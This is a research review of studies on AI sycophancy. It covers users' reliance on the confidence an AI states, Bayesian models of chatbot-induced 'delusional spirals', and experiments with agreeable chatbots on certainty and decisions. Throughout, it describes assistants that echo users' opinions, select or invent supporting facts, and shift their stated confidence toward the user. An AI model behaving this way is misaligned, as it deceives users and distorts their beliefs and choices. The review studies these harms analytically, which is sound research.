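The warning mainly changed how much of the AI's advice people accepted. People warned that their AI was overconfident switched to wrong advice 10 points less often, but they were also 7 points more likely to fail to switch to right advice. Their accuracy didn't improve significantly. People told that their AI was underconfident should have accepted more of its advice, but they didn't accept significantly more. Both groups trusted the AI's answers less than unwarned people did, although it was right just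 as often.

The warning's wording may partly explain the overcorrection. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The wording can't explain why people were reluctant to accept advice from the underconfident AI, since the warning about that AI exaggerated its underconfidence. Li and colleagues suggest that people take poorly calibrated confidence as a sign of poor ability, as they might with a coworker.

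### Does a better format help?

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous, before and after seeing an AI's answer. One group saw no confidence figure, a second saw the AI's raw percentage, and a third saw a percentage corrected for calibration. The fourth saw the corrected figure as a frequency. For example, they might read that in 100 samples like this, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those would actually be benign.

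When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw frequencies were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was higher. The AI's confidence had no detectable effect on switching in the other three groups, including the one that saw the calibrated percentage.

Some of the benefit may have come from exaggerated differences in confidence rather than from the frequency format itself. Cao and colleagues got the 51 by taking 72% of 72%. By the same method, a confidence of 95% becomes 90 truly benign cases out of 100, so a 23-point gap in confidence becomes a gap of 39 cases.

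The frequency display also did not reduce over-reliance. When people were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer in 44% of cases with no confidence shown, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the calibrated percentage and 57% with frequencies. These differences could be due to chance. The AI made only three errors, and on one of them most people were wrong too. The other two accounted for 80 of the 86 opportunities to over-rely, and on those the AI's raw confidence was 94% and 82%. Someone who followed the AI's confidence would have been misled by the 94%, and a better format can't fix high confidence in wrong answers.

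In the same experiment, people whose answer matched the AI's changed it in only 6 of 375 cases. When they kept it, their confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100. People would probably respond the same way to an assistant that agrees with them by adopting their opinion.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from calibration alone. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers, with small bonuses for good decisions. Correcting the model's probabilities reduced its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. The correction made no significant difference to people's trust or to the correlation between the model's predictions and their actions.

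The correlation rose when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated figures for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat a stated probability $p$ as if it were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, an estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The system therefore reports figures that are more extreme than its calibrated estimates, so it might show 80% as about 90%. In both experiments, people's actions correlated significantly more strongly with figures that were both calibrated and adjusted than with figures that were only calibrated.

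A higher correlation means that people followed the model more closely, not that they sorted its good predictions from its bad ones. Correlation is also a poor way to detect the benefits of calibration. If every forecast fell by ten points and people became equally less inclined to cancel, their decisions would change but the correlation wouldn't. The title's question therefore remains partly open, and the city photographs suggest that the average level of confidence matters. The adjustment will also misinform anyone who takes the numbers literally.

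### People's own confidence drifts towards the AI's

The confidence an AI states can also influence how sure people are of their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and rated their confidence every time. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

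People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the middle stage, a modest effect of 0.42 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.30 standard deviations in the last stage, when people no longer had the AI. It did not detectably depend on whether the AI advised the person, shared the decision with them or made the decision itself.

People rated their own confidence on each question before they saw the AI's answer, so this drift is different from being persuaded by a particular answer. They seem to have picked up a general sense of how confident to be. No group completed all three stages without an AI, so practice may explain part of the change, although the gap shrank when the AI was introduced.

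People's confidence drifted toward the AI's, but their accuracy did not change, so the drift affected only their calibration. Someone who is right 64% of the time becomes more overconfident by moving from 70% confidence to 78%, and less overconfident by moving from 95% to 85%. The drift was weaker when people got feedback on each answer, and their confidence in the last stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Without feedback, most of the effect remained.

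A user's confidence is harder to use as evidence when it has drifted toward the assistant's. If someone says she is 80% sure after a week with an assistant that usually sounds 80% sure, her figure partly reflects the assistant's influence. An assistant that raises its own confidence in response is treating that influence as independent support.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

People can learn to discount an AI's stated confidence if its "90%" answers keep turning out wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured how well people do this. On each of 50 trials, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw which colour an AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. They found out immediately and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The animations always had equal numbers of dots of each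 colour, so people could learn only from the AI's confidence.

The AI was right half the time in every group, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy varied. In the standard group, the AI was usually right when its confidence was above 50%. The overconfident AI was more likely right than wrong only when its confidence was above about 75%. For the underconfident AI, that threshold was about 25%. In the reversed group, the AI was probably right when its confidence was low.

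| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard signal. They went from accepting 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers to accepting 19%, while accepting 92% of its right ones. They got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which the warning about city photographs did not help people do. The reversed signal was much harder to use. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group still had an accuracy of 60% or lower, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

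Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities. *Baseline trust*, $b$, is how far a person trusts the AI whatever its confidence, and *sensitivity*, $w$, is how much the person's judgement changes with that confidence. If the AI states confidence $c$, the person's estimate $v$ of the chance that it is right is given by

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \cdot \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes the AI's stated confidence at face value, while someone with negative $w$ has worked out that the signal is reversed. The average person started with $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, and so treated a stated 50% as about 65%.

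After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the outcome $g$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities in proportion to the error:

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of the adjustments, and they differ after right and wrong answers. Suppose someone in the overconfident group starts with $b = 0.62$ and $w = 0.55$. The AI states 90% confidence in an answer, she puts its chance of being right at 86%, and the answer turns out to be wrong. With the average learning rates for that group after a wrong answer (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity), her baseline trust $b$ falls to 0.22 and her sensitivity $w$ to 0.46. The next time the AI states 90%, she puts its chance of being right at 77%.

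Over 50 trials, baseline trust fell to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity to the AI's confidence rose to between 2.7 and 2.9 in the three groups where the AI was more likely to be right when it was more confident. In the reversed group, successful learners reached a sensitivity of −2.15, while the others ended near zero, so they had learned to ignore the AI's confidence but not to invert it. The model correctly predicted 75% of individual judgements.

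The confidence signals were far clearer than those of real assistants. On the log-odds scale, the average confidence of right and wrong answers differed by four times the spread within each group. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.998, compared with the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for language models. Because the confidence of right and wrong answers overlaps much more in real assistants, people would need many more trials to learn the same lesson and could never tell right answers from wrong ones as well.

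### A link that depends on the user

This kind of learning requires repeated feedback. Li and Steyvers told people the result within moments, 50 times in a row, but users of a chat assistant rarely get feedback like this.

It also requires a stable link between confidence and accuracy. In the dot experiment, a stated 80% was as reliable on the last trial as on the first. People can notice when there is no link. Nizri and colleagues included groups for whom outcomes were random and unrelated to the predictions. These groups trusted the system least and followed it less closely than people who saw the adjusted, calibrated figures. User-dependent confidence is harder to detect because the link still exists but changes with the user's opinion.

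When the assistant described earlier states 70% confidence, it is right 50% of the time if the user favoured the answer and 90% of the time if she opposed it. If she gets perfect feedback and sees both cases equally often, she soon learns to treat "70%" as 70%. After that, her disappointments with answers she favoured cancel her pleasant surprises with answers she opposed, so her baseline trust goes up and down around the same value. Under the learning rule above, more trials wouldn't improve her judgement.

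To do better, she would need a separate baseline trust for each case. If she keeps her sensitivity at 1, the right values at 70% confidence are −0.85 for answers she favoured and +1.35 for answers she opposed. To learn these values, she has to remember, when the outcome arrives, what she believed before she asked and how much of it she revealed. Participants in the dot experiment didn't have to do this, because their opinions had no effect on the AI.

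What she has learned can also become outdated if she doesn't keep track, even if the assistant doesn't change. Suppose she starts asking mainly about things she already believes, so that she favours four out of five of the answers given at 70% confidence. Only 58% of the answers given at 70% will then be right. The same can happen if she starts phrasing her questions more confidently, and the drift that Li and colleagues measured suggests that regular use of a confident assistant could make her do so.

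## Whether an informed user can correct for the shift

If experience doesn't teach a user how far an assistant leans towards her opinion, a warning might. The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. The user knows that the assistant tends to side with her.
2. She can estimate how strongly it does so.
3. She gives its agreement correspondingly less weight.
4. Her reliance on it therefore stays appropriate.

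*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) suggests that people may "decode" sycophantic advice, discounting it much as buyers discount advertisements and employers discount top grades from a university where everyone gets them.

The conclusion is too strong even if all three premises are true. In the earlier example, the assistant adopts the user's answer in half of their disagreements. If she knows this, she can discount their agreement and avoid overconfidence. But she still can't get as many answers right as she would with the independent assistant, because she can't recover the assistant's own answer once the assistant has replaced it with hers.

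### Users who don't know about the lean

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) works out what happens to a perfectly rational user when the first premise is false. The user wants to know which of several hypotheses is true. After seeing initial data $d_0$, she gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. She picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, according to these probabilities and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with new data $d_1$, and she updates by Bayes' rule.

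An unbiased chatbot ignores $h^*$ and draws its data from the world. Over many rounds, the user becomes confident in whichever hypothesis best predicts the real data, which is the true one if it is among those she considers.

A sycophantic chatbot draws its data from $p(d \mid h^*)$ instead, so it shows her what she would expect to see if she were right. She takes this for independent evidence. Her average belief in $h$ after one round, taken over everything she might have said and everything the chatbot might have replied, is

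$$\sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \;\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0).$$

The last sum is how often this chatbot produces $d_1$. The denominator is how likely she thought $d_1$ was. The two are equal, so they cancel and leave

$$\sum_{d_1} p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0),$$

which is the belief she started with. The same holds in every later round, so a population of such users gets no nearer the truth on average.

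Each user still grows more certain, because she keeps seeing data that fit what she said. Suppose 100 users consider two hypotheses and each gives the true one a probability of 70%. After a long enough conversation, about 70 of them will be nearly certain of the true hypothesis and about 30 nearly certain of the false one. The average probability they give the true hypothesis is still 70%. With an unbiased chatbot, all 100 would have become nearly certain of the true one.

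This result depends on the user not knowing where the chatbot's data came from. If she knew the chatbot had drawn the data from her hypothesis, she would realise she would have seen the same kind of data whether or not she was right. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so she would stay at 70%, avoiding false certainty but learning nothing from the data.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of the 2-4-6 task, a puzzle in which people guess the rule behind a sequence of numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. They then did the same for two more sequences from GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might show 8-10-12, and one instructed to disconfirm it might show 2-8-14. Both sequences fit the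 true rule.

| Sequences shown | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot, which had no instructions about how to pick sequences, affected people about as much as the one designed to confirm their guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule, so flattery doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

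Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule either, but their confidence fell sharply, so at least they knew they hadn't found it. Some of this contrast could come from uneven dropout, because 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Dropout is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if everyone missing from the random group had failed to find the rule and kept their initial confidence, about 25% of the group would still have found it and average confidence would have fallen by about 48 points.

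The evidence on discovery is weaker for the other comparisons. The difference in discovery rates between disconfirming and confirming sequences (14.1% against 8.4%) could be due to chance. People also couldn't propose their own sequences, which the original task allows. In an ordinary chat, a user who suspects the examples are too convenient can ask for different ones.

It is unclear whether users suspect the shift. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people talked with assistants that were objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic or set to an ordinary baseline. On ratings such as how respectful the assistant was, the baseline didn't differ significantly from the sycophantic versions. The objective assistant stood out as less respectful, scoring 3.66 out of 5 compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. These ratings don't directly test whether people noticed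 the sycophancy, but they give little sign that people find an ordinary assistant less flattering than a sycophantic one.

Some users do notice. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One person had deliberately given ChatGPT weak business ideas and found that it supported all of them. Others had compared its answers with those of rival models, or pretended to be someone else. But Noshin and colleagues found these people by searching for words related to sycophancy, so they can't show how common it is for users to check in these ways.

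### Users who know about the lean but not its size

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate both ignorant and informed users. A claim is either true or false, and the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing "true" or "false" in proportion to her current belief.
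2. The chatbot privately sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the correct answer.
3. The chatbot reports one fact.
4. The user updates her belief.

With probability $\pi$, the chatbot replies sycophantically, reporting whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it replies impartially, reporting one of the two facts at random. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of $\pi$ and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

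The *naive* user believes that every reply is impartial. She almost never spiralled with a fully impartial chatbot. Spirals were significantly more common even at $\pi = 0.1$. At $\pi = 1$ they occurred in half of the conversations, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion she had stated first. A chatbot that made up random claims, without regard to her opinion, caused fewer spirals at every level of $\pi$.

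Barring the chatbot from false claims reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them, because a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which true fact to report. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the right answer, so when the user states the wrong one, an impartial reply supports her 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot supports her whenever at least one of the two facts does, and the chance of that is $1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$.

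The *informed* user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but doesn't know $\pi$. She starts by treating all values of $\pi$ as equally likely, then estimates $\pi$ and the truth of the claim together. She spiralled far less often than the naive user, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. At 0.6 and above the rate declined, because a chatbot that agrees that often is easy to recognise. When the chatbot was also restricted to true facts, spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot from $\pi = 0.2$ upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selectively chosen facts are harder to detect than invented ones.

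A general property of Bayesian reasoning keeps these remaining risks small. If someone starts at even odds and correctly understands how her evidence arises, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all values of $\pi$, so her rate can be somewhat higher at some values. The naive user's rate can reach 50% only because she misunderstands the chatbot. Konigsberg (2026) simulated the same model again in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found that, at a high rate of sycophancy, informing the user cut spirals from about 45% to effectively zero. Chandra and colleagues had already argued that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots.

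An informed user can also be right about every probability and still decide badly. Chandra and colleagues compare this user to the judge in a standard example from economics. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor arranges the investigations so that they incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows this, correctly gives each of these 60 a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts them all.

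In Konigsberg's simulation, the user's chat also affects a second person, who talks to her afterward and takes what she says at face value. An informed user distorts that person's beliefs 85% to 95% as much as a naive user does. Konigsberg measures distortion against what the second person would have believed if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. Much of the distortion could therefore come from information that the informed user never received and so couldn't pass on, rather than from delusions she passed on.

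These results depend on several assumptions. The user states an opinion in every round, so the chatbot's bias shifts along with her belief. She has no other source of information and never learns the correct answer. If she occasionally looked something up, her errors would be less likely to build on each other. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that limit applies only to people who rely on the chatbot alone.

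The informed user still has difficulty because she doesn't know $\pi$. If she knew that the chatbot was always sycophantic but never lied, she would multiply the odds of her opinion by $0.84/0.64$, or about 1.3, when it supported her, rather than by the 1.5 that a naive user assumes. If it contradicted her, she would know that both facts were against her and would divide the odds by 2.25. With this knowledge and enough rounds, she would learn the truth from a fully sycophantic chatbot.

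In the model, the informed user also has an unusual ability to reason about a chatbot that chooses its replies by predicting how a naive user would react. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research that found listeners aren't on guard against speakers who exploit this kind of layered reasoning.

### Agreement has two explanations

A real user has to infer from the assistant's behaviour how far it leans toward her suggestions, and she can't do that from a single conversation. If she says "Venus" and the assistant says "Venus", it may have checked independently or followed her, and she can't tell which from the reply. The assistant's explanation probably won't help, since the explanations in the annotator test by Sicilia and colleagues hardly ever mentioned the user's suggestion.

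More conversations give her a rate of agreement, but this is ambiguous too. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that people who get no feedback judge advisers by how often they agree with them, especially on questions where they feel sure. This works reasonably well if the adviser's errors are independent of their own. If the user is right with probability $a$ and the adviser with probability $b$, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

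$$ab + (1-a)(1-b),$$

so better advisers agree more often with anyone who is right more than half of the time. But as Pescetelli and Yeung point out, people who use this method will overrate an adviser who shares their mistakes.

In the yes-or-no example, the user is right 60% of the time and the assistant that gives way agrees with her 78% of the time. If she knew her own accuracy, she could tell that something was wrong, because even a perfect independent adviser would agree with her only 60% of the time. But if she believes she is right 90% of the time, then by the formula, an independent adviser who agrees with her 78% of the time is right 85% of the time. She would therefore take the agreement as proof that the assistant is competent, and the more she overrates herself, the less likely she is to notice the problem.

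Even clearly excessive agreement between an assistant and a user doesn't prove that the assistant is following her. They may have learned the same things from the same websites, including the same mistakes.

### What would break the tie

The simplest solution is for the user to ask before she says what she thinks. An assistant can't copy an opinion it hasn't seen, so if it then agrees with her, its agreement is real evidence for her view. But questions often reveal the user's opinion. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is.

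Removing an opinion from a question can also remove evidence. One Reddit user in the study by Noshin and colleagues recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas in general, instead of mentioning that one feels unwell after eating them and asking whether they are an allergen. The general question is more neutral, but it leaves out the symptom, which is the most useful information the user could give the assistant. To hide her view without losing this evidence, the user has to separate what she has observed from what she has concluded.

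She could also ask the question again in a new chat and claim to believe the opposite. If the assistant gives the same answer both times, the answer didn't depend on her stated opinion. If it agrees with her both times, she knows its agreement isn't evidence for either answer, but she still doesn't know which is right. This is the most direct test because it uses the question she cares about. But it doubles the work, requires her to argue convincingly for something she doesn't believe, and may fail if the assistant remembers earlier chats.

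An informed user could correct for the shift more easily if she knew how often the assistant disagrees with users who are right and how often it disagrees with users who are wrong. An overall rate wouldn't be enough, because an assistant that agrees with users when they are right can have the same overall rate as one that agrees with whatever they say. But published rates would soon be out of date, and they would have to cover her subject and her way of asking. In the test by Celebi and colleagues, GPT-4's answers matched false claims far more often in international law than in elementary mathematics, so an average over subjects would have been badly wrong for both. To work out the rates from her own experience, she would need feedback on whether her claims were right, which chat users rarely get.

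Training ordinary users to do better has had limited success. For *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) recruited 60 people with little chatbot experience. In each task, participants ranked items by how useful they would be in surviving an emergency, discussed the problem with GPT-4o and gave a final ranking. Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting skills, while the other learned to watch for agreement, keep personal assumptions out of prompts and ask for criticism and evidence.

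After users received the specific training, the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a user's wrong choice at the same place in the ranking were about a quarter of what the control group's results would predict. But GPT-4o was no less likely to include the wrong choice somewhere in its advice, and the users' final rankings didn't become detectably more accurate. The study is small, and since both groups had heard about sycophancy, it tests only the effect of the extra training.

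### Do people discount a lean they know about?

People can be very good at discounting advice when they know the adviser's motives. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 people judged recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card scenario, the recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a bonus of between $0 and $1,000 if the person signed up. People trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less if the adviser cared about them. Their average ratings closely followed the predictions of a rational model, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 across the sixteen combinations of adviser and bonus in each scenario.

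This is the best evidence for the reassuring argument, but it supports only the claim that people discount advice they know is biased, because the researchers told people the exact bonus and who the adviser was. A salesperson on commission also pushes the same product whatever the customer thinks, whereas a sycophantic assistant's advice changes with the user's opinion and may feel like confirmation.

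Discounting was much weaker with a real chatbot and a vaguer warning. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to justify their behaviour. Some saw a permanent banner warning, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." For others, the banner added that this harms relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

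The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than they reduced perceived objectivity. The confidence intervals extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting, so a small benefit is still possible. The experiment also had no group with an impartial chatbot, so it can't show how much a fully rational user should have discounted what the chatbot said. The banner said only that the chatbot "may" agree, not how often it does.

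Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives their decoding argument mixed support. About 1,500 people made decisions such as how much to invest or give away. They stated their initial leaning, and before some of the decisions they talked to a chatbot. The standard chatbot favoured arguments for the person's leaning, yet on average it moved people away from that leaning. A more sycophantic version had almost no effect on the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings. The difference between the two chatbots doesn't prove that people failed to discount the sycophantic one's bias, because even someone who discounted it perfectly would have heard fewer arguments against their leaning and so had less reason to move.

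The more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their decisions than the standard one did, although it reduced errors by less on questions with a correct answer (a difference that was not significant in every analysis). Someone who properly discounted the chatbot's sycophancy should have ended up less sure after the more one-sided conversation. The standard chatbot affected people's choices about as much when they had named sycophancy or flattery as a major concern about AI as when they had not. But nobody knew which version they were talking to, so people may have misjudged how sycophantic it was rather than failed to discount sycophancy they had recognised.

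## Experiments with agreeable assistants

Several research groups have tested how agreeable assistants affect people by building two or more versions of a chatbot and randomly assigning people to them. The versions usually differ in their system prompt, the hidden instructions given to a model before the conversation starts. Researchers might instruct the model to support the user's view in one version and to challenge it in another. These instructions change several things at once, including the assistant's answer, the facts it mentions, how warm it sounds and often how sure it sounds. The experiments therefore test the combined effect of several sycophantic behaviors, and user-dependent confidence is only one of them.

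The results appear to conflict. In some experiments, agreeable assistants made people more convinced they were right. But in the largest test of decisions, talking to a mildly sycophantic assistant moved people away from their initial opinions and made them more accurate.

### Certainty

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of a Reddit post about a conflict. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants read a response that either affirmed the writer's behaviour or agreed with that judgement. In another experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table shows how the sycophantic group's ratings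 differed from the other group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In people's own conflicts, belief in being right was about 5.2 after a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after one with the other, which is the difference between "mostly right" and "roughly balanced". This may be partly because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. It endorsed people's behaviour about as often as commercial models did, so it was not an exaggerated case. On average, 11 such models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit conflicts where the verdict had gone against the writer. The version published in *Science* in 2026 adds that the effects persisted after controlling for the style of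 the response and whether people thought it came from an AI.

Neither experiment in the 2025 version had a group that made its judgements without an assistant, so the sycophantic chatbot may have raised people's belief that they were right, the non-sycophantic one may have lowered it, or both. It is also unclear who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, because Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous ones and heard only one side. Some of the people who became more confident may therefore have been right.

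*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in politics. Its three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. Sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused the change in attitudes. Validation, such as telling people that their view made sense, affected how much they enjoyed the conversation.

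An assistant can make people surer without taking their side. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, gave 31 people three moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that her fiancé had been unfaithful. People chose an option, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and discussed the dilemma with one of three versions of GPT-4o:

| Version | What it did | Average rise in confidence |
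|---|---|---|
| Active sycophancy | Praised the person's choice and disparaged the alternative | 9.0 |
| Passive sycophancy | Said that the decision was entirely theirs and any choice was valid | 8.4 |
| Neutral | Set out arguments for and against each option | 4.7 |

The passive version never endorsed a choice, but it raised confidence almost as much as praise did. In interviews, some people said they had taken its silence as approval, though most found it insincere. The neutral version also raised confidence, so about half the rise in the sycophantic groups may have come from something else, such as having to put reasons into words. The sample is small, and since the dilemmas have no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. People scored lower on open-mindedness after both sycophantic versions. One person said that after a few exchanges with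 the active version, there seemed to be no need to keep talking.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The *objective* version was told to put accuracy before agreement, and the *baseline* had no special instructions. The *soft-sycophantic* version was supportive but could raise gentle concerns, while the *hard-sycophantic* version had to defer to the user even against its own knowledge.

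People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona (roughly 20 discussions) and 3.6% of those with the baseline (roughly five). It fell in 7.0% of discussions with the soft-sycophantic persona and 9.7% of those with the hard-sycophantic one. If agreement were what kept people confident, the hard-sycophantic persona should have produced the fewest drops. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas. The overall test for drops narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes (p = 0.056).

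The prompts also changed how much uncertainty the assistant expressed. The objective persona had to separate what it knew from what it was unsure about, with phrases such as "I am not certain, but...", while the soft-sycophantic persona had to express as little doubt as possible. People who lost confidence after talking to the objective persona may have been reacting to its disagreement, its hedges or its bluntness.

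### Choices

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence against large effects on decisions. In it, a standard chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Each person made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, splitting money with a stranger or paying for a hint about a coin toss. For each decision, the researchers assigned the person to no chat, a standard chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The chats lasted about three minutes and began with a message that stated the person's leaning.

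Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy by listing the arguments for each side of each decision and checking which ones the chatbot raised. They measured the effect on choices by comparing people who had initially leaned toward opposite sides. If sycophancy pushes people further toward the side they already favored, the gap between the two groups' choices should widen.

| | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
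|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it supported the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of its arguments on the user's side | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between opposite leanings, compared with no chat | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (not significant) |

Without a chat, the gap was about one standard deviation, so the standard chatbot closed about a fifth of it. People who leaned towards a higher figure moved down by about 0.11 standard deviations, and those who leaned towards a lower one moved up by about 0.10. At a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, the gap narrowed significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee. Moral and non-moral tasks gave similar results, as did tasks with and without a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed,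 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen.

The 0.22 figure is probably a little too high because three of the tasks offered only two options. Someone who has already chosen the option they leaned towards can only move away from it, so any random change of mind narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's certainty about which option was better, the overall effect fell to 0.13.

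Moving away from an initial leaning isn't always an improvement, since some people lean the right way. In the tasks with correct answers, the standard chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which is the evidence that the chats helped. People also became surer of their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations in those tasks and 0.12 in the others. Their added certainty was at least partly justified where accuracy also rose, although standardised figures can't show whether their confidence ended up matching their accuracy.

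Conlon and Schwardmann argue that an assistant that favours the user's side moves people the other way because they have usually already thought of the arguments for their own leaning. If 38% of the chatbot's arguments oppose that leaning, those may be the ones that are new to them. The researchers also tested other explanations. If the chat had only given people more time to think, tasks with longer deliberation should have shown larger effects, but they didn't. If it had only added noise, accuracy should not have improved, but it did.

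Sycophancy still affected people, however. The gap narrowed less in tasks where the chatbot raised a larger share of supporting arguments. This share was the best predictor of the effect, followed by how much the chatbot agreed with people, and then by flattery. Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts is consistent with this. An assistant that stopped praising its users but still selected facts in their favour might therefore mislead them about as much as before.

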